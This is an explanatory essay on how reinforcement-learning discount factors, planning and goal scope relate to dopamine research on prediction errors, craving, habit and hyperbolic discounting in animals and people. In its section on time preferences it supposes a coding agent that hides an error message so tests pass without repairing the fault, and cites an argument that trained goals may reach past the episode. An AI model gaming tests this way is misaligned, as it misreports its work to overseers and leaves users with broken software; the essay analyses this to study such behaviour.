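# What studies of human craving and habit formation suggest about learned agents' time preferences

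## What does it mean for a trained agent to have a time preference?

A time preference is a tendency to weigh an outcome differently depending on when it arrives. Someone who takes $50 today over $60 next month shows one. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the study of such choices to the Scottish economist John Rae's 1834 work on their psychology. Research on people and animals has since distinguished three things that people commonly call short-sightedness. People discount delayed rewards, often steeply at first and then more slowly, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. They also crave things, so seeing a cigarette packet can make a smoker want a cigarette that brings little pleasure. And they act from habit, doing what they usually do in a familiar place even when the result is no longer worth having.

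Computer systems that learn by trial and error face similar choices. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, can cover up a fault with a quick patch or put more work into a lasting repair. Engineers train many such agents with reinforcement learning, whose mathematics includes a number for how much later rewards count. That number is one of at least four things that people call an agent's time preference, and the four may not match.

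### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent meets a situation (the state) and takes an action, which leads to a new state. The training process assigns a number, the reward, to the result. For a robot in a maze, engineers might set a reward of +1 for getting out and 0 for everything else. Researchers who work with animals use "reward" for the outcome itself, such as a food pellet, when it strengthens the behaviour that produced it. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a set of probabilities, such as going left 70% of the time and right 30% at a particular junction. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. A junction next to the exit has a high value even though reaching it brings no reward.

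Many tasks are divided into self-contained attempts, called episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both what the chatbot writes and how the user replies. Other tasks, such as keeping a power plant running, have no natural end. An episode's boundary matters for learning because training uses the rewards inside the episode to update the actions inside it, and later events don't affect those updates.

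A modern agent's policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used method for changing them. The agent attempts the same task several times. A program scores the attempts and takes the average, then adjusts the weights so that actions in above-average attempts become more likely and actions in below-average attempts less likely. If four attempts to fix a bug score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the successful attempt counts for +0.75 in the update and each failure for −0.25. The update reinforces every action in the successful attempt equally, including any that didn't help. The agent need never see the score, which is used only as a multiplier on the change in the weights.

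### How much later rewards count

An agent may collect rewards at many different steps, so the training process needs a single total by which to compare attempts. That total is the return:

G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ...

Here r1 is the next reward, r2 the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, and delay makes no difference when γ is 1. For values in between, later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, that reward contributes 0.86 to the return if the agent finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to finish quickly.

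The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). Researchers call this sum the effective horizon and use it as a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still contribute substantially to the return. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 10 at γ = 0.9, a case worked through in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), and of 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the steps beyond that horizon carry the other 35%.

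Murphy also interprets γ as a survival rate. Discounting at 0.99 treats the interaction as if it had a 1% chance of stopping at every step. The length of the horizon in real time depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.95, the horizon is about two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second, but more than three hours if each step is a ten-minute program run.

Changing γ alone can reverse an agent's choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an example in which an agent picks between two branches. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². This return is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, peaks at 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and drops to about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The agent goes right only for intermediate values of γ. It goes left when γ is very low because the gain of 50 is heavily discounted, and when γ is very high because the later loss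 nearly cancels the gain. An observer who saw only the left turn could not tell whether the agent was extremely short-sighted or extremely far-sighted.

### Stored tendencies and worked-out consequences

Two agents with the same rewards and the same γ may choose in different ways. A model-free agent relies on stored values or tendencies, built up over many attempts. A model-based agent works out consequences using a model of the world, which here means any internal way of predicting what an action will lead to.

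The two agents behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose both have learned to turn left at the entrance of a maze because the left-hand box holds a larger reward. Someone then empties that box, places each agent beside it so that it can see the box is empty, and returns the agent to the entrance. The model-free agent turns left again because its stored value for "left at the entrance" hasn't changed. That value will fall only after more trips to the empty box. The model-based agent predicts that turning left leads to an empty box, so it goes right on the first try. Using stored values is fast and takes little computation, while prediction takes more and goes wrong if the model is wrong. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between habits, which a cue triggers, and goal-directed actions, which an animal chooses for their expected outcome.

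### From text predictor to agent

Most of the agents discussed here are language models, which engineers train in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Engineers then usually train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning comes last, and Yang and colleagues explain how its terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole response. The reward usually comes once, at the end. It might be 1 if a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, or it might be a score from a separate model trained on human judgements. A coding agent also uses tools by writing commands. A computer runs them, and the results go back into the state.

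Nearly all software for training language models sets γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. A response always ends, so the return stays finite without discounting. A lower γ would strongly favor short correct answers over long ones. If a 5,000-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, the return at its first token would be less than 0.01 even with γ = 0.999.

These training methods are almost all model-free: they adjust the policy directly from scored attempts without first learning to predict the environment. Yang and colleagues point out that one could also see pre-training as building a model of the world (or at least of language), and reinforcement learning as training a policy on top of it. On either view, we can't tell from the training method's label how the finished agent chooses. A language model trained with model-free methods may write out a plan, check where each step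 leads and change course. It may also run the same command it always runs after editing a file. Distinguishing planning from habit requires a test of behaviour, like the emptied box in the maze.

### Four things that go by one name

Economists have faced a similar confusion. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed a formula for choices over time that has the same form as the return, with γ equal to 1/(1+ρ) for a discount rate ρ. A rate of 5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.95 per year. Samuelson thought it arbitrary to assume that people behave this way, but the formula was simple and economists adopted it. Frederick and colleagues object that it combines many motives into one parameter. They use "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed satisfaction, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will happen and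 the expectation that one's tastes will change.

A trained agent's time preference must also be distinguished from the discount that engineers write into its training. For example, suppose a coding agent is trained to repair the payment software of an online shop. In each training episode, it gets a copy of the software with a fault in it, works for up to several hours, and submits its changes. The reward is 1 if the tests pass that day and 0 if they fail. The discount factor, γ, is 1, which means that delayed rewards count in full.

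The agent's *training discount* is how this objective weights later rewards. The weighting is flat within the episode, so a success counts in full for the first edit as well as the last. It is zero after the hand-in, so the reward is still 1 even if the repair corrupts the shop's accounts next month. Anyone with access to the training code can determine the training discount without running the agent.

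*Revealed discounting* is the weighting that an observer infers from an agent's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard set-up, in which an option's value is its reward times a weight that depends on the delay, and the agent picks the option with the higher value. Suppose the coding agent can choose between a patch that saves the shop's staff 10 hours of work this week and a redesign that saves more hours a year from now. If it switches to the redesign once the later saving reaches 15 hours, it gives an hour saved in a year about two thirds of the weight of an hour saved this week. Training doesn't force this figure to match a γ of 1, because no training episode included such a choice. The figure might come from pre-training text, which is full of people making and discussing such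 choices.

The agent's choice might also not measure patience at all. Perhaps it favours the patch because shops often replace their software within a year. Experiments on people have the same problem. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, explains that choices between earlier and later payments directly measure the rate of return a person requires, and that these choices depend partly on factors other than time preference. Frederick and colleagues found that estimates of human discount rates vary enormously across studies, and even within them, partly because researchers use different methods to elicit choices.

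An agent's *planning reach* is how many steps ahead it can work out consequences, whatever it cares about. The coding agent might be able to plan a three-day move of the payment database, with a backup before each stage and a way to undo it, even though training has only rewarded it for passing today's tests. A short reach can look like impatience, because an agent that cannot foresee what the redesign would save will pick the patch however much weight it gives to next year. Rios-Sialer and colleagues isolate this ability by offering a model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline by which the outcome has to count. When the deadline is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. A model that picks the larger sum has failed to work out what the deadline implies, so its choice is not evidence of patience.

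That leaves the *scope of goals*, or how far into the future an agent is trying to affect outcomes. The coding agent might be acting to get today's tests to pass, or to keep the shop's payments working next year. Both goals would lead to similar behaviour during training, because sound repairs tend to pass tests. The behaviour would differ where the tests are incomplete, for instance in whether the agent fixes a second fault that no test covers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out one reason to expect a wide scope, which is that goals do not have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care afterwards whether the problem gets solved. But training could also penalise goals that reach past the episode, so the argument is only a starting point. Scope also differs from revealed discounting. An agent comparing two investments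 for a client may give a payoff in ten years nearly full weight even though none of its own goals extends beyond delivering the answer.

Suppose the coding agent hides an error message to make the tests pass instead of repairing the fault. Calling this short-sighted would be fair, but wouldn't explain why the agent did it. Its training may have given no weight to next month's failures. The agent may give little weight to later benefits when it chooses, may have been unable to foresee the damage, or may have had no goal beyond passing the tests. Research on humans suggests other explanations that have little to do with weighing the future. Hiding the message could be a habit, a routine that a familiar error triggers whether or not it still serves a purpose. It could also be closer to a craving, in which a cue for a reward makes the agent pursue that reward more strongly than its value warrants.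 These explanations call for different remedies. Lengthening the agent's effective horizon, for example, would do little to change a habit.

Engineers choose the training discount directly. We need experiments to find out how far that choice, together with the rest of training, determines an agent's revealed discounting, how far ahead it plans and the scope of its goals. We also need them to find out whether research on craving and habit helps predict the answer.

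## Does dopamine teach, make us want, or both?

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release to influence other neurons. Many of the neurons that release it sit in the midbrain and send long fibres to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Most research on reward concerns one part of the striatum, the nucleus accumbens. Researchers mostly argue about two roles for dopamine other than producing pleasure, though newspapers still describe it as a pleasure chemical. A burst of dopamine may teach, by changing what the brain predicts about future rewards. It may also make an animal want something, by giving a cue a stronger pull on behaviour at that moment.

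If dopamine teaches, it changes what an animal does on later occasions, much as a score changes a coding agent's weights after an attempt. Dopamine that drives wanting would change what the animal does now, even when the animal has nothing left to learn.

### How an error moves from the reward to the cue

The teaching account borrows its mathematics from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe it as an extension of an older psychological model of conditioning, adapted so that learning can happen at every moment instead of once per trial. The learner stores a value for each state and corrects it using the *reward prediction error*, written δ (delta):

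δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value the learner expected from the current state, r is the reward it receives on the way to the next state, and γV(next) is the discounted value of that state. A positive δ means things turned out better than expected. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

Suppose a monkey hears a tone, sees a light, hears a click and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Every value starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learner corrects half of each error. The tone comes at unpredictable moments, so to keep things simple we can hold the value of the wait before it at 0. These are the errors at the arrival of each event:

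| Trial | Tone | Light | Click | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the value of the click rises to 0.5. On the second trial the click's arrival produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light before the juice comes. The juice now produces an error of only 0.5, because the click predicted half of it. The light first produces an error on the third trial, and the tone on the fourth. The values eventually settle at 1 for the click, 0.9 for the light and 0.81 for the tone. From then on only the tone produces an error, of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. If the juice fails to arrive, the error at that moment is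 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The learner only compares each moment with the next. The prediction moves back from the juice to the tone one step at a time, so the learner never has to connect the two directly.

### What the neurons do

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys behave much like the errors in this table. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55% and 80% of the neurons in those experiments fired when a reward or a reward-predicting cue came unexpectedly. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward did not come.

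Dopamine neurons respond to a cue only as long as the cue itself is a surprise. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* discusses monkeys that trained for so long, with such regular gaps between trials, that the response to the cue disappeared as well. Temporal-difference learning predicts this loss, but far too soon. In standard simulations the response disappeared within tens or hundreds of trials, while in the monkeys it took about 30,000 movements.

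The best evidence that dopamine firing causes learning, and doesn't just match prediction errors, comes from experiments on blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the tone together with a light before the same food, the rat learns little about the light because it already expects the food and there is no error to learn from. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) repeated this procedure but made the rats' dopamine neurons fire when the reward arrived, using optogenetics, a technique in which light switches genetically modified neurons on or off. The rats then learned about the second cue, as they would have if the reward had been a surprise.

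Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found that the wiring between the striatum and the dopamine neurons partly explains how the brain performs the subtraction in the formula. They first gave mice an odour followed by stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, in place of a natural reward. Over days of training, D1 neurons in the striatum responded more to the odour, as if they were storing its value. The dopamine neurons developed a burst at the odour and a dip when the stimulation didn't follow, each about 5% of the size of their response to an unexpected drop of water.

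The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns that included steady trains and ramps. The D1 neurons followed each pattern, while the dopamine neurons responded to changes in it, with a burst when a steady train began and a dip when it ended. One would expect this from a circuit that takes the current input and subtracts the input from a moment earlier.

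Campbell and colleagues also used the steady trains to estimate γ. If value stays constant at v and no reward comes, the formula gives δ = γv − v, which is zero when γ is 1 and negative when γ is lower. Dopamine activity during long trains did settle below its baseline, and it fell further when the stimulation was stronger. Their estimate of γ was 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate of 0.56 and well below another of about 0.9. They suggest that the balance of excitation and inhibition in this circuit could explain why animals prefer sooner rewards.

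That would go well beyond the data. At a discount factor of 0.53 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 0.2% of its weight. Even at 0.9 per second, a reward one minute away keeps about the same share. People save for retirement, so their revealed discounting can't simply be the γ of this circuit, although neurons with a range of discount factors might together cover longer delays. The number is closer to a training discount. Campbell and colleagues say that testing its link to choice will require recordings from animals choosing between sooner and later rewards.

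### Looking back for causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attack on the error account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that when something important happens, an animal learns by looking back in memory for whatever tends to come before it, rather than by predicting what will follow a cue. On this view, dopamine marks an event as one whose cause is worth learning.

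A cue and a reward can be weakly associated looking forward from the cue but strongly associated looking back from the reward. Suppose a bell precedes every meal, but a meal follows only one bell in ten. The forward association is 10%, while the backward association is 100%.

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice in eleven tests for which the two accounts imply different results. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times. Under the error account, the response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it rose in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from three seconds to nine. Discounting should have reduced the response to the cue, but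 the response hardly changed, even after the mice had adjusted when they licked. Jeong and colleagues also looked for the backward movement shown in the table above and didn't find it, though Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift in mice the same year.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, replied with an experiment designed to separate the accounts again. Mice learned that an odour predicted water. The researchers then added extra water between trials, leaving the odour's own rewards unchanged. The extra water came without warning for some mice and after a second odour for others. In both groups, more rewards now arrived without the first odour before them, so a learner that looks back should lose interest in that odour. However, licking and the dopamine response to the first odour fell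 only in the mice that received the extra water without warning.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the wait between trials has value. When water may come at any time, the wait already has a fairly high value, so V(now) is higher when the odour arrives and the jump in value is smaller. In the juice example, raising the value of the wait from 0 to 0.3 would cut the tone's error from 0.73 to 0.43.

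Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, answered that mice may treat two odours that predict the same water as partly the same odour, which would protect the first one. In new experiments on forgetting, they taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half of the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking for it. When A led to sugar again, these mice recovered within a few trials, so the old memory had survived. A second group had the same experience with A while B still led to sugar. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. The effect appeared even when the sugar after B came on later days, once the mice had stopped responding to A. It disappeared when the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons during those rewards.

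The result on later days is hard for error-based models to explain. They can protect an old memory by assigning it to a separate context, but then nothing in the models would erase it later. Still, each camp now relies on an extra assumption to explain the other's best experiment: Qian and colleagues assume a particular description of the waiting period, and Jeong and colleagues assume that the mice confuse two odours. In their 2022 paper, Jeong and colleagues complained that researchers can choose the states in a temporal-difference model so freely that the model becomes impossible to refute, but their own side has begun to use some of the same freedom.

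*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* shows that the amount mice learn from each reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. As a result, they needed the same total training time even when the number of cue-reward pairings varied 20-fold. The standard versions of temporal-difference learning tested in the study did not reproduce this.

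### Ramps and actions

Another puzzle is that dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. An error signal shouldn't do this, because learning should have removed any predictable error. Dudhabhate and Costa note that a small change to the theory can produce such a ramp. If the animal's sense of value rises more steeply near the goal than discounting alone implies, each step brings a new positive error.

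In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested when dopamine ramps appear. Mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second later. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds, and the tone either held its pitch or changed steadily as the reward approached. Dopamine ramped up only when the gap was short and the pitch was changing. The ramps appeared or disappeared within a day of a change in the schedule, even though the wait for the reward was always the same. Ramps depended on the gap in the same way when mice ran down a virtual corridor.

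Floeder and colleagues had predicted this from the causal account, in which an animal that gets frequent rewards searches only its recent memory for causes. They accept that the experiment doesn't rule out the alternatives. If dopamine signals value directly, a short gap would have to make discounting steeper to produce the ramp. If it signals an error, one existing model would need a short gap to make discounting shallower. Neither theory explains why the gap would have either effect. But on either theory, γ would depend on how often rewards come, so an estimate from one task might not hold in the next.

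Some dopamine signals seem to have nothing to do with reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, near its rear end, rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, but barely responded to the reward, whatever its size. The response to turning shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.

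This pattern fits an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a mouse has turned left 90% of the time after a sound and does so again, the error is about 0.1. The error is much larger after an unfamiliar sound. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release there during a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice after that sound. The stimulation did not change the choice under way, and the mice did not seek out places where they received it. A learner with only this signal would keep repeating whatever it happened to do first, and in simulations it never learned the task. A simulated learner that also used reward prediction errors learned faster than one that used reward prediction errors alone. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that action prediction errors may be a mechanism for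 habit.

None of this overturns the 1997 recordings. In the same task, dopamine towards the front of the striatum closely followed reward prediction errors. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the reward account. It reports that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the region most central to that account, also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues that rats have no reason to value. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal surprise, whether about a reward, an action or simply what comes next.

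### Wanting without liking

All of these accounts treat dopamine as a signal for learning, which would affect behaviour only later. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, looked for an immediate effect. They re-examined recordings of mice that lick a spout when an odour predicts water. On the last day of training, when the mice had nothing more to learn about the odour, they licked more on trials where the odour had produced a larger burst of dopamine (average correlation 0.33).

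A correlation like this could arise if the mouse smelled the odour better on some trials. Hennig and colleagues therefore looked at an earlier experiment in which other researchers had silenced dopamine neurons during the odour on a random half of trials. The mice licked less on those trials. In simulations where licking depended only on stored value, random silencing had no such effect, because its effect on learning carried over to all later trials. This is strong evidence that dopamine plays a direct role, though Hennig and colleagues know of only one experiment of this kind. Dopamine also can't produce licking on its own. In another study, stimulating dopamine neurons during an odour that never led to water did not make mice lick.

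Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge had argued since 1993, when they published their theory of addiction, that dopamine directly produces "wanting" but not "liking". "Wanting", which they also call *incentive salience*, is the pull that a cue exerts on behaviour, and the quotation marks distinguish it from a considered desire. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward. They also claim that in some people repeated drug use leaves the dopamine system over-responsive for years. Drug cues then exert a stronger and stronger pull, while the drug gives no more pleasure than before, and sometimes less.

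Researchers can test this in rats by using facial reactions to measure liking, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all of the dopamine in the striatum of rats, up to 99% in some animals. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still showed the usual signs of pleasure at sugar in their mouths. Conversely, Peciña and colleagues (2003) found that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice but showed no greater pleasure when they tasted it.

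Wyvell and Berridge (2000) showed that wanting can depend closely on a cue. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar and separately learned that a signal meant free sugar. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into the nucleus accumbens and tested the rats' lever pressing with no sugar available. The drug greatly increased pressing while the signal was on, but it did not increase the rats' pleasure reactions to sugar.

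The best evidence that wanting is more than learned value comes from an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013. Rats learned that the appearance of a particular lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, which they hated, so they kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that induced a state of severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before they had tasted salt in their new state. The lever's stored value was still negative, because nothing had happened to correct it. A model-based learner could make this switch, as Dayan and Berridge acknowledged in 2014, but a model-free one could not. Hunger has a comparable effect on dopamine itself. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues found in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent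 Manner* (2016) that rats' dopamine response to a food dropped as soon as they had eaten their fill of it and recovered once they were hungry again.

Individual rats also respond differently to the same cue. When a lever slides out shortly before food arrives elsewhere in the cage, some rats go to the food tray and others approach the lever and gnaw it. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, but Flagel and colleagues (2011) found that the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever only in the rats that approached the lever. The shift shown in the table above may therefore reflect the cue becoming attractive as much as it becoming informative.

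There is less evidence from people. Leyton and colleagues (2005) gave cocaine users a drink that temporarily lowers dopamine production. The users reported less craving, both when they saw drug cues and after taking cocaine, but no less euphoria. They also took just as much cocaine, which is hard to explain if craving is central to addiction.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), Robinson and Berridge defend their theory's original claims against rival accounts of addiction, including those based on habit, withdrawal and weakened self-control. They also point to evidence that wasn't available in 1993, such as the compulsive gambling or shopping that some patients with Parkinson's disease develop while taking drugs that boost dopamine. These patients come to want ordinary rewards unusually strongly, without having spent years pairing a street drug with its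 cues.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

David Redish proposed a different explanation of addiction in 2004, one that needs only the teaching role. In ordinary learning the error shrinks as the prediction improves, so the value of a cue stops rising once it matches the reward. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine chemically, whatever the user expected. Redish represented this as an extra amount, D, that prediction cannot remove:

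δ = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, and D

The error after taking the drug is therefore never less than D. If D is 0.5 and the learner adds a tenth of each error to its stored value for the drug, every dose raises that value by at least 0.05, and 100 doses raise it by at least 5. The value keeps rising with further doses, whereas the value of a meal worth 1 stops at 1. The user eventually values the drug above everything else, even though the learning rule is ordinary.

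The model predicts that drug cues should escape blocking. Suppose a tone already predicts food worth 1, and a light with a value of 0 is added. The combined prediction still equals the food's value, so the error is 0 and the light gains nothing. If the reward is a drug, the error is at least 0.5 however well the tone predicts it, so the light gains at least 0.05 on each pairing and reaches a value of 1 within 20 pairings.

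Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking. Rats that already had one cue for cocaine learned little about a second. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for the same large dose of cocaine and then cut the dose on one of them. Redish's rule implies that the value of that lever should have kept rising, but the rats' preference for it fell. Jaffe and colleagues (2014), however, found no blocking in the rats that responded most strongly for nicotine. The model has still failed its main test as a general account of addictive drugs.

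The model's arithmetic may still be sound. When Steinberg and colleagues added artificial dopamine bursts at the moment of reward, the bursts undid blocking, as an irremovable D would. Perhaps cocaine fails to do this because it raises dopamine over seconds and minutes, while the optogenetic burst was brief and precisely timed. Redish and two colleagues later listed the mechanism as one of ten ways decision-making can go wrong in addiction.

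### What craving does to choices over time

Discounting depends on when an outcome will arrive, whereas craving depends on what the person has just seen and on the state of their body. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) added this to the temporal-difference framework by multiplying the reward by a factor κ (kappa), which rises and falls with the state of the brain and body. A change in κ immediately changes the value of the reward but doesn't affect the discount factor, γ.

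A woman who gave up smoking last month might value a cigarette now at 5 and waking up tomorrow without having smoked at 10. She gives tomorrow a weight of 0.8, so she compares 5 with 8 and doesn't smoke. Then a friend puts a packet of cigarettes on the table. If the sight of it doubles how much she wants a cigarette, she compares 10 with 8 and reaches for the packet. After the friend goes home, the values are 5 and 8 again. Her patience hasn't changed at any point, because she has given tomorrow the same weight of 0.8 throughout.

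Discounting alone could produce the same lapse only if the weight she gives tomorrow fell from 0.8 to below 0.5 when the packet appeared and recovered when it was taken away. This drop would also make her less willing to wait for money or anything else while the packet was on the table. And discounting wouldn't explain why people crave drugs they have stopped enjoying, since discounting a pleasure doesn't create a desire for a drug that gives none.

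Steep discounting can still play a part. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that people who discount money steeply are more likely to smoke and to drink heavily. Someone who gave tomorrow a weight of only 0.4 would smoke with or without the packet, so learning to value tomorrow more would help them. It would do less for someone who smokes because of the cue, since the cue can keep its effect through a long period without the drug. Jeong and colleagues trained mice to expect alcohol after a tone, then played the tone without alcohol until the mice stopped licking. The mice began licking again soon after the alcohol returned.

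## Why do people prefer sooner rewards, and why do they change their minds?

A cue such as a cigarette packet can change someone's mind in a moment. People also change their minds simply because time has passed. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrow an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. If asked in February, most people would choose to spend seven hours on their tax return on April 1 rather than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, many would rather put it off, even though the delay adds an hour of work.

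People who start saving for Christmas in January often spend the money on a summer holiday. In a *preference reversal* like this, someone chooses the larger, later reward while both are distant, then the smaller, sooner one when it is close. Whether impatience leads to a reversal depends on how the weight someone gives a reward falls with delay.

### Three discount functions

*Exponential discounting*, the form that reinforcement learning uses in the return, takes the same fraction off a reward's value for every day of delay. A reward of size A that arrives in D days has the value

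V = A·γ^D, which is the same as V = A·e^(−rD),

where r is the discount rate.

*Hyperbolic discounting* uses a formula that psychologists take from James Mazur, who studied choice in pigeons:

V = A/(1 + kD)

A larger k means steeper discounting. *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which the economist David Laibson used in an influential 1997 paper, leaves immediate rewards at full value and gives all later ones the value

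V = A·β·δ^D

Here δ (delta) is an ordinary discount factor, not the prediction error, and β is a number below 1 that reduces the value of any delayed reward once, however long the delay. Economists call this extra reduction present bias.

Suppose someone can have $50 now or $100 in 10 days. The table shows what each formula makes of that choice, and of the same choice with 30 days added to both options:

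| Discounting | $50 now | $100 in 10 days | $50 in 30 days | $100 in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (γ = 0.93 per day) | 50 | 48.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.2 per day) | 50 | 33.3 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 per day) | 50 | 45.2 | 18.5 | 33.4 |

The exponential discounter takes the $50 both times. To see why this must be so, let the $50 be t days away and divide the value of the $100 by the value of the $50:

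100·γ^(t+10) / (50·γ^t) = 2γ^10

The t cancels, so the comparison comes out the same however far away the two rewards are. An exponential discounter with γ at 0.93 always prefers the $50, because the ratio is 0.97, while one with γ at 0.95 always prefers the $100, because the ratio is 1.2. Exponential discounters can be extremely impatient, but they won't change their minds just because time passes.

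The hyperbolic discounter reverses its preference because the first 10 days of delay remove two thirds of a reward's value, while extending the delay from 30 to 40 days removes only 22% of the value it had at 30 days. With k at 0.2, the switch comes when the $50 is five days away and both options are worth 25. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter in the table prefers the $100 until the $50 is available immediately.

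Anyone who expects their preferences to reverse has a reason to restrict their later choices. An exponential discounter would have no such reason, because their preferences don't reverse as a reward gets closer. Dasgupta and Maskin mention savers who put their Christmas money in accounts they can't easily draw on. In a 1972 experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, pigeons also learned to commit themselves in advance so that they could not switch to the impatient choice.

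### A mixture of exponential discounters

Hyperbolic discounting can arise from a group of exponential discounters with different rates. For example, if one discounter has a γ of 0.5 per day and another has a γ of 0.99, the average weight they give to a reward falls by about 25% over the first day, mostly because of the impatient one. By day 10 the impatient one gives the reward almost no weight, so the average falls by only about 1% between day 10 and day 11. The pair therefore looks impatient about the near future and patient about the distant future.

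With the right mixture of rates, the average is exactly hyperbolic. Suppose the rates r follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. The density of this distribution is (1/k)·e^(−r/k). The average weight of a reward D days away is then

∫ e^(−rD) · (1/k)·e^(−r/k) dr = (1/k) · 1/(D + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kD)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero to infinity.

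Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish built a learner on this principle in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. Temporal-difference learning applies the same γ at every step, so a single learner of this kind can only discount exponentially. They simulated many small learners instead, each with its own γ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and let them vote on each action. (Drawing γ evenly amounts to drawing r from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the derivation above applies with k equal to 1 per time step.)

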